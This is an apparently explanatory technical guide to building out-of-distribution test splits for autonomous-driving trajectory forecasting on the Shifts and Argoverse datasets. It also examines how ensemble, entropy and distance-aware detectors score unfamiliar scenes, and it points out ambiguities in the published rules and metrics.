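The wet Moscow scenes are not part of the canonical download, so the weather-only test requires the full dataset. Copies downloaded during the competition may not be enough for the city-only test, because the evaluation scenes that participants received in October 2021 lacked the true future paths and the tags. Yandex Research scheduled the release of both for 30 November 2021.

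The driving data have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0), which allows non-commercial use and changes to the data if users credit the source and share modified versions under the same terms. A university group can publish its own split, but a company would need separate permission to use the data in a product. The code has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The competition later became an independent international collaboration with its own code repository. According to a November 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, that repository was last changed in July 2023. Anyone planning a test would do well to download the full dataset and check its tags first.

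### How the choice of scenes affects the contrast

All the data in Shifts come from Yandex's fleet. The same kind of perception system produced the tracks in every city, and Yandex's own cartographers made the maps. This is a strength of the dataset, because a detector has less opportunity to recognise a city by its file format or sensors than it would if the data came from two companies. But Yandex released only part of what its cars recorded, and the way it selected scenes affects the difference between the ID and OOD sets.

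The 600,000 scenes are a sample from a much larger collection recorded over eight months, and the sample favors scenes where Yandex's own forecasting system made mistakes. A mistake can only be identified once the future is known, so the sample includes many scenes that begin normally and end with a surprise, such as a car that stops for no obvious reason. A detector receives only the first five seconds, which may look like those of any other scene.

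This selection could have widened or narrowed the gap in difficulty between Moscow and the other cities, depending on how strongly it favored failed scenes. Suppose the system failed on 5% of Moscow scenes and 10% of Ann Arbor scenes, and Yandex picked each failed scene ten times as often as any other. Failures would then make up 34% of the Moscow sample and 53% of the Ann Arbor sample, a wider gap than before. If Yandex picked failed scenes a thousand times as often, the shares would be 98% and 99%, and the two cities would look almost equally hard. So a tester can't use the gap within Shifts to work out how large the gap is in everyday traffic.

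Yandex also sampled more heavily from places where its cars drove less often, which gives the smaller cities enough scenes for a test. Because of this sampling, the proportion of OOD scenes in the Shifts evaluation set (27%) does not indicate how often a real fleet would encounter unfamiliar places.

The cleaning probably affects the weather more than the cities. Yandex removed scenes with any detected failure of the onboard system, and scenes in which the tracks clearly broke the laws of physics, for example through impossible accelerations or cars that ran into each other. Noise alone can produce an impossible acceleration. With the position error σ and time step Δt from the earlier calculation for speeds, an acceleration computed from three successive positions has an error with standard deviation

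√6 · σ / Δt²

At five positions per second, a 10-centimetre position error produces an acceleration error of about 6 m/s², which is close to the hardest braking possible on dry asphalt. Heavy snowfall makes impossible-looking tracks more likely, even after the tracker's smoothing, and Yandex discards the whole scene when one appears. The snowy scenes that remain are probably those where the sensors worked fairly well. Real collisions may also be missing, because they look the same as tracking errors in the data.

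A similar filter applies to individual vehicles. Malinin and colleagues evaluate forecasts only for prediction requests with all 25 future positions, which excludes cars that disappear behind a lorry or that the sensors lose in the snow. This removes some of the cases where bad weather would matter most.

Parked and waiting cars weaken the contrast further. In the evaluation portion, 433,576 requests are tagged as stationary vehicles, slightly more than the 413,920 tagged as moving forward. A stationary car in Ann Arbor has the same track as one in Moscow, a single point repeated for five seconds. The Ann Arbor car is labelled OOD and the Moscow car ID, and only the map and the other road users can distinguish them. Such cases make up a large part of the test for a detector that scores each request separately. A tester can use the manoeuvre tags to report results for moving and stationary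 vehicles separately.

### The drop in forecasting accuracy

All five models in the table below forecast less accurately in the new cities. Malinin and colleagues tested two baseline models that work from bird's-eye images, each as a single network and as an ensemble of five. Behavioural cloning (BC) learns to imitate recorded driving, and the Deep Imitative Model (DIM) learns a probability distribution over paths. Wiederer and colleagues tested HiVT*, their version of a newer forecasting network that takes tracks and lanes as lists of coordinates. The table gives errors in metres on the evaluation set.

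| Model | minADE, ID | minADE, OOD | Increase | Weighted ADE, ID | Weighted ADE, OOD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% | 1.104 | 1.407 | 27% |
| BC, five networks | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% | 1.028 | 1.299 | 26% |
| DIM, single | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% | 1.551 | 1.883 | 21% |
| DIM, five networks | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% | 1.424 | 1.754 | 23% |
| HiVT* | 0.394 | 0.473 | 20% | 1.031 | 1.234 | 20% |

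The increase in error is larger at the end of the forecast. The minFDE rises by 40% for the single BC network, from 1.733 to 2.420 metres, and by 29% for HiVT*, from 0.748 to 0.968 metres. Small differences in speed or direction add up over five seconds, so a change of city should be most visible in the final position.

The choice of model affects minADE more than the city does. HiVT* is more accurate in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor than any of the baselines are in Moscow. Weighted ADE also depends on how well a model ranks its own paths, and on this metric HiVT* in those two cities is only about level with the ensemble of BC networks in Moscow. Using five networks instead of one lowers most errors in the table a little but leaves the relative increase almost unchanged.

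Bad weather alone is unlikely to cause the increase. If the single BC network made the same error on dry scenes in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Moscow, 0.829 metres, its error on wet scenes would have to be just over 2 metres to raise the OOD average to 1.084 metres. That is about two and a half times the Moscow error, even if wet scenes made up the full 21%. Most of the increase must therefore come from the cities, unless wet scenes contain far more than their share of the requests.

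The development cities seem to be an easier test than the evaluation cities. On the development set, the minADE of the single BC network rises by 17% from ID to OOD, from 0.818 to 0.960 metres, and that of the single DIM network by only 9%. The ID errors are almost the same on both sets, so the difference between the sets comes from the OOD scenes. This is consistent with Skolkovo being so close to Moscow, although Malinin and colleagues don't report errors by city. Researchers who tune a detector on the development set are therefore tuning it on a milder shift than the one in the final test.

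The published averages also show how many requests come from each group. If w is the share of requests from OOD scenes, the error over the full evaluation set is

full = (1 − w) · ID + w · OOD

The single BC network has a minADE of 0.880 metres on the full set, so w = (0.880 − 0.829) / (1.084 − 0.829) = 0.20. OOD scenes make up 27% of the evaluation scenes but contain 20% of the usable requests. On the development set, the same calculation gives 12% of the requests from 26% of the scenes. If Moscow test scenes have 14 to 15 requests each, like those in training, the OOD scenes have about ten each in the evaluation set and five to six in the development set. Streets in the other cities may be less busy, or the sensors there may lose sight of more cars. Either way, a detector could partly separate the cities by counting vehicles, as with the Modena recordings.

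A model trained in Moscow may make larger errors in another city because the city is unfamiliar or because its scenes are harder to predict. Displacement error grows with speed, so if fewer cars in Ann Arbor are stationary, or if they drive faster, the errors will be larger there even for a model trained in Ann Arbor. To separate the two causes, a researcher could add the unused training scenes, 19,349 from Ann Arbor and 5,276 from Tel Aviv, to the Moscow training data and test the model on the same evaluation scenes. If the error then falls close to the Moscow level, unfamiliarity caused most of the increase. If it hardly changes, the scenes are probably harder to predict.

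## Making an out-of-distribution split from Argoverse

Argoverse has no official OOD set, so a tester has to remove a group of scenes from the training data, train a forecasting model on the rest and treat the removed scenes as OOD. The result depends partly on how Argo AI had already selected and divided the scenes.

### The official splits

Chang and colleagues divided Argoverse 1 into 205,942 training, 39,472 validation and 78,143 test scenes. They reserved separate areas of each city for validation and testing, about an eighth and a quarter of the city respectively. The sets total 323,557 scenes, 1,000 fewer than the total usually given. Both totals appear on the Argoverse website.

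Wilson and colleagues randomly divided Argoverse 2 into 200,000 training, 25,000 validation and 25,000 test scenes. The training and test scenes come from the same six cities and often the same junctions. No two scenes overlap in time, but two can come from the same 30-second log. If one of them went into the training set and the other into the test set, the training data include the same cars a few seconds before or after the test scene.

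Consecutive scenes in Argoverse 1 overlap by 2.5 seconds, so a car recorded from second 0 to second 5 can appear again in a scene that runs from second 2.5 to 7.5. The two observed seconds of the later scene then fall within the future that the model learned to predict from the earlier one. The official split largely prevents this leak between training and test data because it separates scenes by area of the city, and neighbouring scenes usually fall in the same area. A new random split would not prevent it.

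Argo AI also searched for interesting scenes to include in Argoverse. For Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues scored every track for intersections, turns, lane changes, high median speed and strongly varying speed, giving turns and lane changes more weight because they are rare. A scene needed at least two high-scoring tracks, and the highest-scoring one that was visible throughout became the focal vehicle. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues scored the type of road user, its motion, map complexity, the surrounding traffic and the relation to the self-driving car. Turning and fast vehicles are therefore more common in Argoverse than on the road, and removing them to make a split removes much of what Argo AI was looking for.

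Neither version of Argoverse lets a tester select scenes by weather, so the separate weather test that is possible on Shifts can't be done here. According to *Motion Forecasting*, the online guide to Argoverse 2, each scene has an ID, timestamps, tracks, the ID of the focal track and the name of the city. In Argoverse 1, a scene's map identifies the city. Argo AI recorded in different seasons and kinds of weather, but the forecasting data don't include the season or weather of each scene. Navarro and colleagues note that weather and time of day are generally missing from driving datasets of this kind.

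### Describing scenes and withholding some of them

With ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues offer a simple scheme for making such splits. A function c assigns each scene s a description c(s), such as a number, a category or a list of features. A rule f then uses the description to place the scene in the training data or withhold it:

f(c(s)) = seen or unseen

Seen scenes serve for training and validation, and unseen scenes only for testing. All four recipes below fit this scheme.

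| Recipe | Description of a scene | Withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manoeuvre | Turn direction or top speed of the focal vehicle | Left turns, right turns or fast tracks |
| 2. Road shape | Cluster of road-geometry features | Three of ten clusters |
| 3. City | Name of the city | One or more cities |
| 4. Other dataset | Source of the recording | The whole other dataset |

Navarro and colleagues tried the scheme on about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For one split, they withheld the 15% of scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the self-driving car, and deleted those road users from the withheld scenes. For another, they scored each scene by how relevant it was to the car's safety and withheld the top 15%. For the last, they turned each road map into a graph, sorted the graphs into ten clusters and withheld the most clearly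 separated clusters, which contained mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

As a control, they also split the scenes at random. The table gives the change in error from seen to unseen scenes, averaged over five forecasting models.

| Split | minADE | minFDE | Brier-FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| Many irrelevant road users | +23.8% | +21.1% | +19.6% |
| High safety relevance | +13.6% | +10.9% | +9.3% |
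| Unusual road layouts | +12.7% | +13.0% | +11.3% |

The random split changed the average errors by less than 1%, while the designed splits raised them by 9 to 24%. No single model's displacement error changed by more than 1.3% under the random split, so the larger increases are unlikely to be due to chance. But Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences between the designed splits may not be meaningful.

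As with the new cities in Shifts, the withheld scenes may simply be harder to predict. The split by road layout helps check this because the naive model doesn't receive a map, so an unfamiliar one can't directly affect it. The naive model's minFDE fell by 4.6% on the withheld layouts, while the other four models' minFDE rose by 8 to 37%. The tracks were therefore probably no harder to predict, and the unfamiliar maps are the more likely cause of the increases.

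All these figures measure forecasting error, not how easy the out-of-distribution data is to detect. A split that raises the error by 20% may be harder to detect than one that raises it by 5%.

### Recipe 1: remove a manoeuvre

De Vita and colleagues made three splits of Argoverse 1 by removing left turns, right turns or fast tracks from the training data. They trained a separate HiVT forecasting model for each split and tested it on the full official validation set, counting scenes of the removed type as OOD and all others as ID. None of the validation streets appear in the training data, so ID and OOD scenes do not differ in that respect.

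To find turns, they take three consecutive positions of the focal vehicle, Pᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁ and Pᵢ₊₂. These give two steps, Δpᵢ = Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ and Δpᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ₊₂ − Pᵢ₊₁, and the cross product of the steps shows the direction of the turn:

φᵢ = Δpᵢ,ₓ · Δpᵢ₊₁,ᵧ − Δpᵢ,ᵧ · Δpᵢ₊₁,ₓ

A positive φ means a left turn, a negative φ a right turn, and zero straight motion. Suppose a car's positions, recorded in metres every tenth of a second, are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.04). The steps are (1, 0) and (1, 0.04), so φ = 1 × 0.04 − 0 × 1 = 0.04, a slight left turn. De Vita and colleagues add up the values of φ along the track and compare the sum with a threshold of 1 or −1.

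The sum depends on speed as well as on the angle of the turn. For a car that covers ℓ metres per time step at a steady speed and turns through a total angle Θ in radians, it is approximately

φ_total ≈ ℓ² · Θ

A right-angle turn (Θ = 1.57) gives a value of 1.57 at 36 km/h but 0.39 at 18 km/h. To reach the threshold of 1, the car has to turn at about 29 km/h or more. Many drivers take junctions more slowly, so their turns would not count, but a car following a gentle 15-degree bend at 72 km/h reaches 1.05 and would. If the released code applies the formula as printed, whether a path counts as a turn in this benchmark depends partly on speed. A tester who wants to isolate turning can divide each φᵢ by the product of the two step lengths, which leaves the sine of the angle between them. The tester would also need to leave out very short steps, because position noise would dominate their direction.

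#### Two uncertainties in the turn rule

De Vita and colleagues write that they remove tracks with φ_total < 1 in the experiment "turn_right" and tracks with φ_total > −1 in an experiment also labelled "turn_right". The second label is presumably a misprint for "turn_left".

Even with that correction, the thresholds don't match the description of the experiment. Removing every track with φ_total below 1 removes straight driving as well as right turns, leaving only clear left turns in the training data. Removing only right turns would require the rule φ_total < −1.

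| Rule for the right-turn experiment | What remains for training | What counts as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: remove φ_total < 1 | Clear left turns | Right turns, straight driving and slow left turns |
| As described: remove φ_total < −1 | Left turns, straight driving and slow right turns | Clear right turns |

De Vita and colleagues say they chose the thresholds to give the model a strong directional bias, and elsewhere they mention removing a large portion of the tracks. Both remarks fit the printed rule, but neither confirms that it is the rule they used. Anyone who wants to reproduce or interpret their scores should check the rule in the released code and count how many scenes it leaves.

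The label also appears to use the future path. The sum in the paper runs to point N, which marks the end of the future in the paper's notation. The threshold of 1 suggests the same. The turning car in the example adds 0.04 per step, so its sum is only 0.72 after the two observed seconds and reaches 1 only if the rest of the track is included.

This affects how well any detector can do. Consider a car that drives straight towards a junction for the two observed seconds and turns left in the third. If the label uses the full track, the scene is OOD, although its input may be the same as that of a car about to drive straight on. Suppose that half of all left turns begin this late, and that their inputs are distributed exactly like those of ID scenes. A detector can then do no better than chance on that half, so even if it recognises every other turn, its AUROC is at most

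0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

In practice, a turning lane or early braking may reveal some late turns. This limit doesn't apply if the label uses only the observed track. A tester who makes a new split can use that label, or report early and late turns separately.

#### The speed split

For the speed split, De Vita and colleagues compute the speed at each time step from the distance between successive positions:

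vᵢ = √((xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²) / 0.1 s

The rule removes a track if its highest speed exceeds "the median of observed velocities". If this is the median of the tracks' top speeds, the rule removes half of the training data, or about 103,000 scenes. If it is the median of all individual speeds, the rule removes more than half, because it keeps a track only if its speed never exceeds the median.

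The maximum is also sensitive to noise. With the speed error of 1.4 m/s from the earlier example, the highest of 49 computed speeds would typically exceed the true speed by about 3 m/s, so a car driving at a steady 10 m/s could have a recorded maximum of 13 m/s. Timing adds a smaller error, because the formula assumes exactly 0.1 seconds between positions, while Wilson and colleagues say Argoverse 1 was sampled at only approximately ten positions per second. Some OOD tracks may therefore be jittery rather than fast. A high percentile of the speeds, or the average over half a second, would be more reliable than the maximum.

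#### What else differs between the groups

Turning vehicles are usually at junctions, so the OOD scenes have more complicated maps and more crossing traffic. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising junctions. The fairest ID comparison for left turns is with vehicles that drive straight on or turn right at junctions. For the speed split, a simple baseline is to use the highest observed speed as the OOD score. If a detector does no better than this baseline, there is little evidence that it detects anything other than speed.

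The removed manoeuvre can also still end up in the training data. The rule applies only to the focal vehicle, so other cars in the remaining scenes may still turn left. If the forecasting model also trains on their futures, it learns left turns from them. Mirroring scenes to create extra training data causes the same problem, since a mirrored right turn is a left turn.

### Recipe 2: withhold some road shapes

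Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, built a benchmark called argoverse-shift that divides Argoverse 1 by the shape of the road:

1. For each scene, compute 21 features, such as the angle through which a lane bends and the position of its boundaries.
2. Reduce these to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most.
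3. Sort the scenes into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each scene to the nearest of ten centres. Each cluster is a "domain".
4. Use domains 0 to 6 for training and validation, and domains 7 to 9 for the OOD test.

The split has 143,202 training scenes, 35,800 validation scenes from the same seven domains, and 66,412 scenes from the three unseen domains. The total is 245,414, the same as the official training and validation sets combined.

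A scene is OOD here if its road geometry belongs to a cluster absent from training. Ye and colleagues plot the domains against each other and take the lack of overlap as a sign that the division worked. But k-means always divides the plane into regions that don't overlap, even when the scenes form one continuous cloud. Two nearly identical roads on either side of a boundary between seen and unseen domains then get different labels, and no detector can reliably separate them. A tester could leave out scenes near that boundary, or check whether the AUROC rises with distance from it.

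Ye and colleagues tested five forecasting models on this split, then repeated the test in Frenét coordinates, which measure positions along and across the nearest suitable lane and so make a bend look much like a straight road. The errors are minADE in metres for six predicted paths.

| Model | Seen domains | Unseen domains | Increase | Increase with Frenét coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 | 1.969 | 210% | 21% |
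| LSTM with map | 2.087 | 2.262 | 8% | 0.7% |
| WIMP | 0.751 | 0.831 | 11% | 1.6% |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 | 0.765 | 7% | 1.5% |
| HiVT | 0.764 | 0.860 | 12% | 1.6% |

The new coordinates remove most of the increase for every model, which is good evidence that the split tests road shape. They may also make detection harder, because a model that copes well with a shift can be a poor basis for detecting it. If the model's features no longer change much between a bend and a straight road, a detector that uses those features has less information to tell the two apart.

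The nearest-neighbour result in the seen domains looks suspicious. The method copies the futures of the most similar training tracks, yet its error is lower than that of any neural network in the table. On the official split, Chang and colleagues measured errors of 1.68 to 2.60 metres for map-based versions of the method. The seen-domain scenes are probably not easier, because the LSTM has almost the same error on them as on the official split (2.09 and 2.08 metres).

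One possible explanation is that the random division of the seen domains placed overlapping recordings in both training and validation. A car that drives steadily through both scenes would then be a very good neighbour to copy. Differences in how the two groups implemented the method may also contribute, since the Frenet version has an error of only 1.00 metre even in the unseen domains.

Such a leak would lower a detector's scores for ID scenes and raise the AUROC for reasons unrelated to road shape. Keeping the official training and validation areas avoids this. The tester trains on the seen domains in the official training set and takes both ID and OOD scenes from the official validation set. If each domain makes up the same share of the validation set as of the training set, this leaves about 28,800 ID and 10,700 OOD scenes.

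The paper gives only examples of the 21 features, so reproducing the benchmark exactly requires the original feature code or the list of domain assignments. Anyone building a new version has to put the features on a common scale first, or a feature that runs into the hundreds of metres will dominate one measured in radians.

### Recipe 3: hold out a city

Holding out a city is the split closest to the official Shifts test. With Argoverse 1, the tester trains on Pittsburgh and treats Miami as OOD, or the reverse. Argoverse 2 covers six cities, so the tester can hold out each in turn and report six results.

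Argoverse 1's official areas already provide a fair comparison. The model trains on Pittsburgh's training streets and is tested on ID scenes from Pittsburgh's validation streets and OOD scenes from Miami's. All test streets are new to the model, but only the OOD ones are in a new city.

In a random split of Argoverse 2, ID scenes often come from junctions the model saw in training, while every junction in the withheld city is new. A high AUROC could then mean that the detector recognises unfamiliar streets, and it might flag a new part of Pittsburgh as readily as Miami. To check this, a tester can use the Argoverse software to locate scenes within each city, withhold a district of every training city, and compare scores for three groups: familiar streets, new streets in a familiar city, and streets in the withheld city. If the scores rise mainly between the first two groups, the detector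 is responding to new streets in general.

Argoverse covers only parts of Miami and Pittsburgh. Its website lists Beverly Terrace, Edgewater and Town Square for Miami, and Downtown, the Strip District and Lower Lawrenceville for Pittsburgh. Differences between these neighbourhoods may not hold across the two cities. The map also has 204 kilometres of lanes in Miami but only 86 in Pittsburgh, so a model trained on Pittsburgh has probably seen less variety. A fair comparison of the two directions should therefore use the same number of scenes and, if possible, the same number of streets.

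Some properties of the files could reveal the city even if the traffic were the same. Raw coordinates could do so because Argoverse 1 gives positions relative to an origin in each city. Chang and colleagues avoid this in models without a map by shifting and rotating each track so that its observed part starts at zero and ends on the positive x-axis. The height of lane points could also reveal the city, because Pittsburgh is hilly and Miami is flat. The tester should remove height unless it is part of the intended test.

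Other differences are real but small. Lanes suitable for driving average 3.84 metres in width in Miami and 3.97 in Pittsburgh, with standard deviations of 0.89 and 1.04 metres. If the widths followed bell curves, the width of a single lane would distinguish the cities with an AUROC of

Φ(0.13 / √(0.89² + 1.04²)) ≈ 54%

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A scene contains many lanes, so a detector could combine this weak evidence, but lanes on the same street tend to have similar widths.

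Cities also differ in their mix of road users. Argoverse 2 labels motorcycles and pedestrians, while the Argoverse 1 forecasting data puts all road users except the focal vehicle and the self-driving car into one class. A detector on Argoverse 1 can infer the mix of traffic only from how the tracks move, so the same pair of cities could be easier to distinguish in Argoverse 2. In both versions, climate can't be separated from location, because Miami has no snowy scenes to compare with those of Pittsburgh or Detroit.

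### Recipe 4: test on another dataset

Training on Argoverse and testing on another dataset needs no rule for dividing scenes, and the forecasting model can use all the training data. Scenes are then labeled OOD because a different company or project recorded them, so the label covers much more than new streets.

Wilson and colleagues compared several datasets, and some of the differences would be easy for a detector to use.

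| | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 10, approximately | 10, exactly | 10 | 5 |
| Scene length | 5 s | 11 s | 9.1 s | 10 s |
| Average track length | 2.48 s | 5.16 s | 7.04 s | Not given |
| Types of road user to predict | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

An average track covers about half of a scene's time steps in both versions of Argoverse, but 77% in Waymo. A detector could tell Argoverse from Waymo by counting missing time steps, which depend on the sensors and the tracker as well as on the traffic. Missing fields are a worse problem, because a detector can identify every Argoverse 1 scene if a program fills in zeros for the velocities and headings that Argoverse 1 lacks.

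Converting the format can leave traces of its own. Suppose a tester adds points to Shifts tracks to reach ten positions per second, and places each new point halfway between its neighbours. The change in speed at every added point is then exactly zero, which almost never happens in a real track. It is safer to drop every second position from Argoverse. A reasonable procedure for comparing Argoverse with Shifts is:

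1. Cut both datasets to the same observed period and five positions per second.
2. Keep only fields and map elements that both provide, and crop the maps to the same area.
3. Keep only vehicles as targets, and use one target per scene.
4. Try to identify the dataset from simple quantities such as the number of tracks, the share of missing positions and the jitter.

If the last step succeeds, a high AUROC for the actual detector is little evidence that it recognizes unfamiliar traffic. Even careful matching leaves differences that are hard to remove, as Yao and colleagues showed with Argoverse 2 and Waymo.

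Testing in both directions helps to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. A WIMP model trained on Argoverse 1 did worse on Argoverse 2, but Argoverse 2 is also harder. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the test, a model trained on Argoverse 2 had a minFDE of 2.05 metres on Argoverse 1, compared with 1.14 for a model trained on Argoverse 1. Training on the harder dataset didn't fully prepare the model for the easier one. The Argoverse 2 model learned to predict six seconds ahead and the Argoverse 1 model three, which may explain part of the gap. Wilson and colleagues also name differences in cities, selection rules and types of road user as possible causes.

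### Controls for a new split

For every recipe, the most informative control is to train a second model on a dataset of the same size that includes the withheld group, then test the detector with the same ID and OOD labels. If a detector reaches an AUROC of 70% when the training data contain no fast cars and 65% when they do, most of its success comes from a score that rises with speed, whether or not the model has seen fast cars in training. A score that depends only on unfamiliarity should give an AUROC close to 50% with the second model.

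Swapping the in-distribution and OOD cities is another useful test. A score that doesn't depend on the training data and reaches 70% with Miami as OOD will reach 30% with Pittsburgh as OOD, because only the labels have changed. A detector that has learned what is normal in its training city should exceed 50% in both directions, though the two figures may differ.

Anyone testing on several splits should also check how much the OOD sets overlap. Navarro and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of scenes two test sets share by the number that appear in either. Two random test sets, each containing 15% of the scenes, would overlap by about 8%. Their split by road layout overlapped by 9%, close to chance, with each of the other two designed splits, which overlapped by only 1% with each other. On Argoverse, the left-turn and speed splits of De Vita and colleagues probably overlap more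 than chance would suggest, because their turn measure grows with the square of speed. Good results on both would then be weaker evidence than good results on two independent splits.

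## Computing an out-of-distribution score for a forecasting model

Some detectors compute an OOD score from the paths that a forecasting network's decoder predicts, along with their weights and spreads. Others use the encoder's latent features. One recent method uses the gradient of a loss, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the network's internal values change.

Each detector below scores one scene at a time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) instead tracks forecast errors over time, which requires a continuous recording.

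### Agreement within an ensemble

Malinin and colleagues adapted their Shifts baselines from Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), a method for planning a self-driving car's own path. It uses K networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. For each prediction request:

1. Each network generates ten paths, so there are 10K candidates.
2. Every network computes the log probability of every candidate, including those from the other networks.
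3. The method averages the K log probabilities of each candidate.
4. It keeps the five candidates with the highest averages.
5. It averages those five values and reverses the sign, so low confidence becomes a high OOD score.

With five networks, this means 50 candidates and 250 log probabilities per request. In symbols,

U = −(1/5) Σ_d (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y_d | x)

where qₖ(y_d | x) is the probability density that network k gives to path y_d for input x. A second version replaces each average with the mean minus one standard deviation, which penalises disagreement more heavily. Malinin and colleagues label it "Lower Quartile", although on a bell curve that value is the 16th percentile and not the 25th.

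The order of the steps matters when reimplementing the method. A footnote in the Shifts paper describes step 5 as averaging the path confidences. Elsewhere in the paper, these are the five scores after a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The average of five such weights is always 0.2, so every input would get the same OOD score and every AUROC would be exactly 50%. The published AUROCs aren't all 50%, so the baselines presumably use the log probabilities from before the softmax.

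A simple case shows what U measures. Suppose two networks predict one coordinate with the same spread σ, and their means are a distance d apart, with midpoint m. The average of their log probabilities for a position y is

constant − log σ − (y − m)² / (2σ²) − d² / (8σ²)

The last term doesn't depend on y, so disagreement lowers the confidence of every candidate. But U also rises with σ, even when the networks agree perfectly. A Shifts path has 25 positions with two coordinates each, so doubling every σ raises U by 50 · ln 2, or about 35. The two networks' means would have to differ by about 2.4σ in every coordinate to raise U by the same amount.

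A busy junction in Moscow can therefore get a higher OOD score than an unfamiliar but quiet street in Ann Arbor. With a single network, there is no disagreement to measure, so U reflects only the spread.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, separate disagreement from spread using entropy H, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

I = H(average of all forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)

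I is the mutual information between the forecast and the choice of network. Suppose every network gives left and right a probability of one half at a T-junction. The averaged forecast has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does each network's own forecast, so I is 0. Now suppose half of the networks give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1. The averaged forecast is the same, but each network's own forecast has an entropy of 0, so I is about 0.69. A detector based on I would flag the junction only when the networks' forecasts differ.

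The entropy of a real forecast has no exact formula, so Distelzweig and colleagues estimate it. They fit a mixture of bell curves to each network's predicted endpoints, draw samples from it, and average the samples' negative log probabilities. They tested the method on nuScenes and created OOD inputs by deleting parts of the tracks or lanes. These deletions imitate a perception fault, which may affect an ensemble quite differently than a new city would.

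Variances give a simpler way to separate data uncertainty from disagreement between networks, and *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses them for pedestrians. The average of the networks' variances represents data uncertainty, and the variance of their means represents disagreement. If two networks each predict a variance of 1, with means at 0 and 4, the data uncertainty is 1 and the disagreement is 4. Distelzweig and colleagues consider variance less suitable for forecasts with several separate paths, because a single mean can fall between two roads.

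Training several networks takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo dropout instead uses repeated forecasts from one network, each with different random parts switched off. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes both approaches for motorway traffic. Forecasts from an ensemble can differ more than those from dropout, because separately trained networks tend to reach different solutions, while dropout explores small variations on one.

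All these methods rely on networks agreeing on inputs like their training data and disagreeing on others. However, networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. If five networks trained in Moscow learned that cars keep to the middle of the lane, they may all confidently predict the same wrong path for a car following ruts in the snow.

### Spread and distance from a single network

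The cheapest score is the spread of one network's forecast. Wiederer and colleagues included such a baseline, a negative log-likelihood under the predicted mixture. The true future isn't available at that moment, so the likelihood presumably refers to the model's own paths. For the centre of a predicted path with weight πₖ and spreads σₜ, ignoring overlap with the other paths, it is

−log πₖ + Σₜ log(2πσₜ²)

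where the π inside the sum is the number 3.14. The value is large when the path has a low weight or a wide spread. To work as an OOD score, it requires the network to predict wider spreads in unfamiliar scenes, but nothing in ordinary training ensures this. The network learned its spreads from familiar scenes only and can predict a narrow spread anywhere.

A spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. It replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions have a larger variance far from its training examples. Jeremiah Zhe Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and tested it on image and text classification.

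Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, applied the idea to Shifts and came second in the competition. Their detector works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the lanes, crossings and tracks in a 120-metre square around the vehicle into a feature vector.
2. A spectrally normalised layer, which limits how much it can stretch distances, transforms that vector into a new one, d.
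3. The method computes 2,048 random cosine features, Φ = √(2/2048) · cos(b − Wd), where W and b are fixed random numbers.
4. The OOD score is U = ΦᵀΣΦ, where Σ is a matrix with small values in the directions that are common in the training data.

Σ is the inverse of a matrix that accumulates ΦΦᵀ over the training examples. Suppose there are only two features, and all 100 training examples have Φ = (1, 0). If both diagonal entries of the accumulated matrix start at 0.1, they end at 100.1 and 0.1. A new input with Φ = (1, 0) then scores 1/100.1, or about 0.01, while one with Φ = (0, 1) scores 1/0.1, or 10.

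Pustynnikov and Eremeev use a running average instead of a plain sum. Each update multiplies the old matrix by 0.9999 and adds 0.0001 times the new batch's contribution. The starting value of 0.1 therefore shrinks to 37% of its size after 10,000 updates and to less than 0.005% after 100,000. Scores for unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on how much of it remains. Scores for familiar inputs depend on the batch size, because the update sums over the batch. These effects probably explain why Pustynnikov and Eremeev found the method sensitive to batch size and the amount of data.

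The score also levels off at large distances. The random numbers in W correspond to a length scale of 20 units in feature space, and once an input is several times that far from all training data, moving it farther away hardly changes its score.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that SNGP measures distance between hidden features, so those features have to preserve the differences between inputs. The usual design, as *probly* (2026) describes it, therefore applies spectral normalisation to every residual block of the network. Pustynnikov and Eremeev normalised only one layer, placed after an ordinary encoder. If that encoder produces the same features for a street in Tel Aviv as for one in Moscow, no later layer can separate them. This problem, called feature collapse, affects every detector that works on latent features.

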